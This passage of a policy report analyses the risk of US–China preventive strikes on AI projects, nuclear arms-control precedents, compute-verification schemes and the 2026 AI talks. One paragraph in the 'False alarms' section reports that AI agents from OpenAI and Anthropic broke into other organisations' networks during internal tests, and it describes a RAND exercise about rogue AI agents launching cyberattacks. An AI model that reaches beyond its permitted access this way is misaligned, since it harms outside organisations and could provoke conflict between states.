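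Some coverage presented these options as advice. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes the command in its headline to Stokes, although it also quotes his warning about escalation. It reports him as saying that the United States *should* try to sabotage a Chinese AGI, whereas Wilkins writes *could*.

Stokes still wants the government to take the military option seriously. At an online event after the report came out, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify military action, including strikes before China has AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might use them in future.

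The exercise that Stokes recommends could make an attack less likely if the players have to deal with a realistic Chinese response. The American studies of 1963–64 may have had the same effect.

Stokes worries that China will make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics, and leave the United States behind. But the United States would still have far more chips than China. If it could steal the new method, it might catch up within months and not need to bomb anything. Stokes concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets, so theft would also need preparation.

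### The Chinese reaction

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It also noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said the meaning of an attack "needs no elaboration". This reads as a nuclear warning, although a newspaper can make one without committing the Chinese government to anything.

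The commentary presents CNAS as close to the US government because one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. It warns that Stokes's ideas could become official policy when CNAS staff take government jobs. This concern is reasonable, since officials do move between the two. But it may also lead Beijing to take a think tank's list of options as a sign of what Washington intends.

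The Global Times also misread Stokes. He said at the online event that earlier policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons and then worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications", and that today's policymakers should do the same with AI. The newspaper quoted the phrase as an admission that the report had been meant to influence policy from the start. The mistake did no harm, but governments could misread each other's statements in the same way during a crisis.

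### What does Beijing believe about AGI?

China's leaders have little reason to attack American AI projects unless they think those projects could produce something decisive. Specialists disagree about whether they think this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China is pursuing both. It cites AGI initiatives by Beijing and several provinces since 2020 and a national plan from August 2025 with targets linked to AGI.

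Stokes takes a position between the two. He considers four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but the goal of building it does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

Part of the disagreement is about language, because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, considers the weaker meaning a safe reading of Beijing's 2017 use of the term. But the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general-purpose models separately and tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards AGI, so the term probably does mean AGI there. The older documents are therefore weaker evidence of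 Beijing's interest in AGI than the new plan is. Still, the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will transform everything.

Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to require more than software that improves itself. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu AI, describes a loop that passes through the physical world:

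1. Developers build a model that understands language and images and can predict what will happen around it.
2. They give it a body, such as a robot, so that it can act on those predictions.
3. The results of its actions become training data, which improve the model for the next round.

This loop would be much slower than one that runs entirely on computers, because robots take time to build and move. It also suits a country with few advanced chips and a huge manufacturing industry, and Qian suspects that the chip shortage has helped make the theory popular. Not every Chinese company accepts it. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and Zhipu AI itself treats coding agents as central. Lu (June 2026), who works at a foreign policy institute in Shanghai, also described the American and Chinese approaches as diverging, in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General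 Intelligence*.

If China's leaders hold this view, they are less likely to launch a preventive attack over American progress in software, because they would expect AGI to come slowly and would not think the United States could gain a decisive advantage from software alone. The danger is that they could suddenly change their minds. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced about AGI, but feared that China would suffer more if it became convinced late.

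The bargaining model supports his fear. In the earlier example, when a war would cost 3, a declining state attacked only if it put the chance of a large fall in its power above 44%. Suppose Beijing puts the chance at 5% today, and a spectacular American demonstration raises its estimate to 50%. China would cross the threshold with no time to catch up or negotiate. A government that had worried about AGI for years could have used that time to build its own chips and seek a deal.

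Chinese leaders' beliefs about AGI are already shifting. In April 2025, Professor Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng defines AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. According to Qian, the wording of the new Five-Year Plan closely follows what Chinese AI scientists had been saying. But nearly all of this evidence comes from industrial policy and scientists' speeches. We know much less about what the Chinese armed forces, which would plan any attack, think of AGI.

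Washington could make the opposite mistake and overlook a Chinese intelligence explosion. Qian points out that Chinese developers are automating AI research without calling it that. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code, about the share that Anthropic reported four months later. Both figures are the developers' own claims, and neither measures how much faster their research has become. Still, an intelligence agency that searched only for Chinese plans to build AGI would miss this work. Stokes's proposal to track inputs and the performance of models would work better, because it doesn't depend on what developers say they are building.

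### False alarms

The clearest recent case of misperception between the United States and China involved an analyst's use of AI. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), CNN reported in September that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to write an intelligence report in the spring. The intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. This was during the war with Iran, so American commanders had particular reason to worry about such a cargo (*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, ynet, 2026). The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

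Officials called off the operation when they found the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war", according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

The source may have exaggerated the danger of war. In 1993 American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than an agreed inspection, but it might still have ended in nothing worse than a diplomatic protest.

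The *Yinhe* case also shows that analysts make such mistakes without AI. But AI could make false alarms more frequent by letting each analyst write more reports. If one report in 1,000 contains a serious false alarm, an agency that goes from 1,000 reports a year to 10,000 will produce ten false alarms instead of one, unless it also checks more carefully. An official who mistakes a chatbot's confident prose for the work of an experienced analyst may check less carefully.

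A mistake about an AI project would be harder to correct. Somebody can eventually open a ship's containers, but if an American agency wrongly concluded that a Chinese data centre was running fully autonomous AI research, nobody could settle the question by looking at the building. The officials in the spring case also had time to discover the error before anyone boarded the ship. Officials who believed that a rival was weeks from superintelligence might have less time.

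AI systems could also cause an incident that looks like an attack by a government. Biddle recounts that software from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal tests. In RAND's robot insurgency exercise, which began with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese AI laboratory by accident, Beijing might well suspect sabotage. If it saw American AI companies as part of American state power, it would have little reason to believe the company's explanation.

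### What secrecy hides

Governments have strong reasons to hide their plans for sabotage, so the public record may leave out the most important evidence. American officials secretly considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963–64, and historians needed more than 30 years to piece together the details. Stuxnet became public only because the worm spread beyond its target and security researchers found it. Because Stokes no longer works for the government, he can publish options that an official preparing the same operations could not.

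The absence of known attacks is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose we thought there was a 20% chance that one of the two countries had already sabotaged the other's AI, and that 75% of such operations would stay hidden for years. Seeing no sign of sabotage should then lower our estimate only to about 16%. A missile strike on a large data centre could not stay hidden, so we can be almost certain that neither country has carried one out.

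## Inspection, restraint and reassurance: the nuclear record and proposals for AI

An attack on a rival's AI project is more likely if power is shifting fast, if neither side can see how far the other has progressed, if the stronger side cannot commit to not exploiting its strength, or if nuclear forces look vulnerable. Governments faced the same dangers after 1945 and tried to reduce them through agreements as well as threats.

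| Arrangement | How countries would check compliance | Danger it addressed | What it left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | International ownership of mines and plants, plus inspectors | A fast shift in power, and uncertainty | Inability to commit while the plan took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspectors at nuclear sites | Uncertainty about states without the bomb | The superpowers' own weapons, and members' freedom to leave |
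| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | Vulnerable nuclear forces | Better offensive missiles |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. A government that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the rules whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions. The American report on which Baruch based his plan also recommended spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its own soil.

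The two sides could not agree on who should move first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later, which meant the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. This was a commitment problem, because whichever side moved first had to trust the other to follow.

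Baruch also insisted that no country could use its veto to escape punishment, and Moscow expected to be outvoted. A UN commission approved his plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might have refused any version of it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

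The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise not to build any. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, under which IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material a country should have with what they can measure. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth, such as 8 kg of plutonium, within a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it still needs enrichment. This gives neighbours some warning, so they have less reason to attack because of a rumour. If AI research ran at ten times its ordinary pace, a month's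 delay in detecting a violation would allow what is now ten months of progress.

Iraq evaded the safeguards by working on enrichment away from the declared sites that inspectors visited. The IAEA later gained wider access, but only in countries that agreed to it. Members can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Each new nuclear power would have reduced the influence of both, so they had a common interest in stopping it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty made cheating harder. Iran, for example, had accepted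 inspections before it began pursuing the means to build a weapon, which made its work harder to hide.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty is a poor precedent for an agreement by the United States and China to restrain themselves. The superpowers used it to restrain other countries, and neither had to let inspectors into its own bomb factories. The treaty is a better model for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states, which Washington and Beijing could both want even while racing each other.

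### The ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. If 500 warheads had survived a first strike, 100 perfect interceptors would still have let 400 through. Neither side could therefore hope to attack first and then shoot down the surviving warheads.

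Each country used its own satellites instead of inspectors to check that the other was keeping to the treaty, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Missile defence depended on huge radars that took years to build, which gave the other country time to react. In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never entered service.

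Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles and making them more accurate. The treaty therefore protected retaliatory missiles from being intercepted, but not from being destroyed in their silos. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

A similar treaty could help during an intelligence explosion by banning systems that rivals could see being built, such as thousands of orbiting interceptors or a large ocean surveillance network. It could not cover image-analysis software that finds mobile launchers.

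### Why inspections can make an attack easier

Most weapons are harder to monitor from a distance than a giant radar. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure a country is complying, but whatever they see may also help an enemy attack it. One of the paper's cases is Iraq in the 1990s, where American intelligence reportedly used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the services that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American aircraft bombed many of those services' buildings.

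Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to each country. A country that cheats gains another 6 if nobody notices, but if it is caught, the agreement collapses and it loses the 2. To deter cheating, inspectors then need a better than 75% chance of detecting it. Suppose also that a country would lose 30 in an attack guided by what the inspectors saw. The country will refuse to sign if inspections that thorough raise the chance of such an attack by more than about 7 percentage points.

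The larger the reward for cheating, the more reliably inspectors have to detect it. If the payoff from cheating were 38, they would need more than a 95% chance of catching it. An agreement on superintelligence would need especially thorough inspections because a successful cheat might gain a strategic monopoly.

### Civilian and military AI look the same

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military versions look alike and it is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is easier to control because its uses are much narrower, so an inspector at a power station learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who wanted to know what an AI model was for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it, which would expose military weaknesses and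 trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" unworkable for the most general models.

They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could look like an automated cargo ship until someone fitted missile launchers. A network of farm drones could become a military one within hours if the change required only retraining its software.

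Governments can sometimes make weapons distinguishable again from similar technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Neither country did this to help arms control, but it made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart.

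Vaynman and Volpe want to do the same for AI deliberately, through a cartel of leading states and companies. Members would agree that military AI must carry a verifiable digital watermark, run on distinct hardware or separate networks, and be able to explain its decisions. They would audit one another and share military AI only with countries that followed the rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from markets. American chemical firms had a similar motive for supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention, because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

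The cartel would reduce uncertainty about which weapons use AI, but it would do little to reduce uncertainty about what an unreleased model inside a civilian laboratory can do, which matters most here. A company could automate AI research without building anything military, and the watermark rules would not apply to it.

Vaynman and Volpe also make the cartel depend on conditions that an intelligence explosion would probably violate. A cheater must not be able to keep a secret advantage for long, the advantage must be limited, and the first country to reach AGI must not become far more able to eliminate its rivals. They assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. The cartel is therefore a plausible way to manage gradual progress, but it would be weakest during an intelligence explosion, when the danger of a preventive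 attack would be greatest.

The claim that AI lacks choke points is less convincing, because about ten plants make the world's most advanced chips, which inspectors could count.

### Verified limits on computing power

A limit on computing power would slow the shift itself, and inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Yonadav Shavit described one way to check compliance in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

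1. Inspectors track advanced chips from the factory, so they know who owns them.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a record of the model it is training.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the owner has to show that the records match a permitted training run.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by checking a small sample of chips. If the run used 1% of a country's chips, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors would learn much less than if they read the company's code, so the trade-off between transparency and security would be milder. Some trade-off would remain, because an attacker could use a list of every large data centre to choose targets.

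Three difficulties remain even if the checks work. One is that better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the limit has to fall at the same rate to stay equally strict. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds about every five weeks, though a strict limit would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

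Automated research doesn't require a single enormous training run. A company could obey a limit on training and still run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers. An agreement meant to prevent an intelligence explosion would have to restrict how countries use their chips as well as how many they use for training.

The hardest part of limiting computing power is deciding how much each country may have. If the United States has about ten times as much as China, an equal limit would take away its lead, while a freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent. A compromise would let China catch up slowly, but American leaders would have to accept a gradual loss of power, which gives them a reason to refuse or to attack.

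Either country could also leave the agreement. If its unused chips were still in working data centres, it could switch them on the same day and be far ahead before its rival reacted. Storing surplus chips in a third country would give the rival more warning. This would make a broken promise less dangerous, although it would not solve the commitment problem.

### Shared development

A joint project would address the shift in power directly, because both countries would get the same AI at the same time. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, and its idea of spreading nuclear plants among countries would apply to data centres too. If no country hosted more than a third of the computers, none could take over the whole project by seizing the ones on its soil.

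One advantage of sharing a model over sharing a nuclear plant is that the United States cannot take back the weights once China has a copy. China therefore doesn't have to trust an American promise about that model, but it would still have to trust the United States to share the next one. During an intelligence explosion the next model might matter far more, and each partner would be tempted to use what it had learned to develop that model in secret.

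Mueller mentions less ambitious forms of cooperation, such as technology exchange between American and Chinese companies. A group of American allies that excluded China might also reassure Chinese leaders a little, if they thought the allies would restrain the United States. But sharing AI also gives the recipient better means of attack, and an American government that is restricting chip sales is unlikely to give away its best models.

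### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller's chapter considers what a state could do to stop rivals from attacking its AI projects, with or without an agreement.

**Protect.** A state can defend, hide, harden or duplicate its data centres so that an attack would probably fail. This doesn't depend on anyone believing its promises. But the state has to pay for the defences in advance, and they may slow its own progress. An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected, including staff. Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if attacking is costly. In the earlier example, a strike that let the laggard catch up was worth 4.5 to it. A cyberattack with a 1% chance of achieving this would be worth trying at any cost below 0.045, including the expected cost of retaliation.

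Mueller also counts attacking the rival's weapons first as a form of protection, because it reduces the damage the rival can do. It is the most dangerous form, because the rival may respond with a larger war.

A state can threaten to retaliate if attacked. This is cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces, and it probably works well against a missile attack on American or Chinese soil. It works less well against small or deniable attacks. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not be enough, because a state that is behind could willingly sacrifice its own weaker projects to destroy the leader's. Threats of harsher retaliation are less believable. A clear red line makes a threat more credible, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

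**Reassure.** A state can make peace more attractive by being open about its AI, sharing the benefits or leaving itself vulnerable. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative seemed hopeless. Of the three approaches, only reassurance addresses that hopelessness. But rivals tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and they trust actions more than words. Reassurance also faces the commitment problem, because the leading state can stop the rewards once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they depend on the recipient's continued good behavior.

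The approaches can undermine one another. MAIM's supporters recommend that a country leave its data centres exposed to reassure its rival, but the country then cannot make them as safe as possible. Openness reassures the rival but also reveals where to strike. Some measures avoid these conflicts. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks threaten only those planning such attacks, and backup power stations cannot be used to attack another country.

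Mueller also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The White House has moved in the opposite direction by adopting "super intelligence" as its name for all AI. Chinese officials may treat this as a slogan, but Washington would find it harder to reassure them that a new model was nothing special after calling every model superintelligent.

### AGI Rideout

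Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy mainly on protection. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means relying on a secure second strike instead of launching on warning. They want the United States to be similarly able to absorb AI-enabled attacks. They do not propose slowing AI down, and they want to leave later leaders as many choices as possible.

The strategy's great advantage is that it needs neither Chinese consent nor verification by inspectors. By reducing vulnerability, it also makes uncertainty less dangerous, because a government that knows its forces and data centres can survive the first attack has time to find out what happened. China could do the same by moving its launchers and dispersing its computers, which would probably make the United States safer.

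The strategy does not address the speed of the shift in power or the commitment problem, and like any hardening, it may tempt the lagging state to strike before the defences are complete. It is therefore better at preventing a war started by mistake than one started by a government that has correctly concluded it is about to be dominated.

Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI projects has a nuclear precedent. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. The agreement has survived several armed clashes, which suggests that such promises can hold even when relations are bad. But neither country was about to become vastly stronger than the other, so the agreement has not been tested by the kind of shift in power that an intelligence explosion could bring.

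### Where the US-China talks stand

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety, Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

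Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept its own.

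The incident channel addresses uncertainty after something goes wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could prompt a call. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows that by mid-November they had not publicly defined an incident or said who would answer the call.

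A call would help only if the other side had reason to believe it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that an intrusion by American software was deliberate. If Washington would always call after an accident but only half the time after an attack, a call should lower Beijing's estimate to 33%. If Washington would call either way, a call by itself should not change Beijing's estimate. The Americans could send the software's activity logs as evidence, but these might reveal how their best models work. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, so Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

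American and Chinese defence officials also held the first meeting of a working group on preventing and managing crises on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They announced no specific agreements. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, so it may stop answering calls in a crisis.

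Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control.

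TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because an officer who studies a machine's advice before approving it would look much the same to an observer as one who approves it without thinking. The understanding could still make an accidental war less likely if both armed forces follow it. But it does nothing to stop a human leader from ordering an attack on a data centre.

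In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Such discussions are the only part of the current diplomacy that could address the vulnerability of nuclear forces. The declaration alone offers little reassurance, because Russia signed a similar one in January 2022, invaded Ukraine the next month and put its nuclear forces on higher alert days later.

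Nothing in these talks would slow an intelligence explosion or constrain whoever wins it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, so the sales give China less of a stake in Taiwan's factories than their supporters hoped.

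The talks may also be fragile because they are part of the trade negotiations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before the trade truce expires in January. A dispute over minerals or chips could interrupt discussions that concern neither. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
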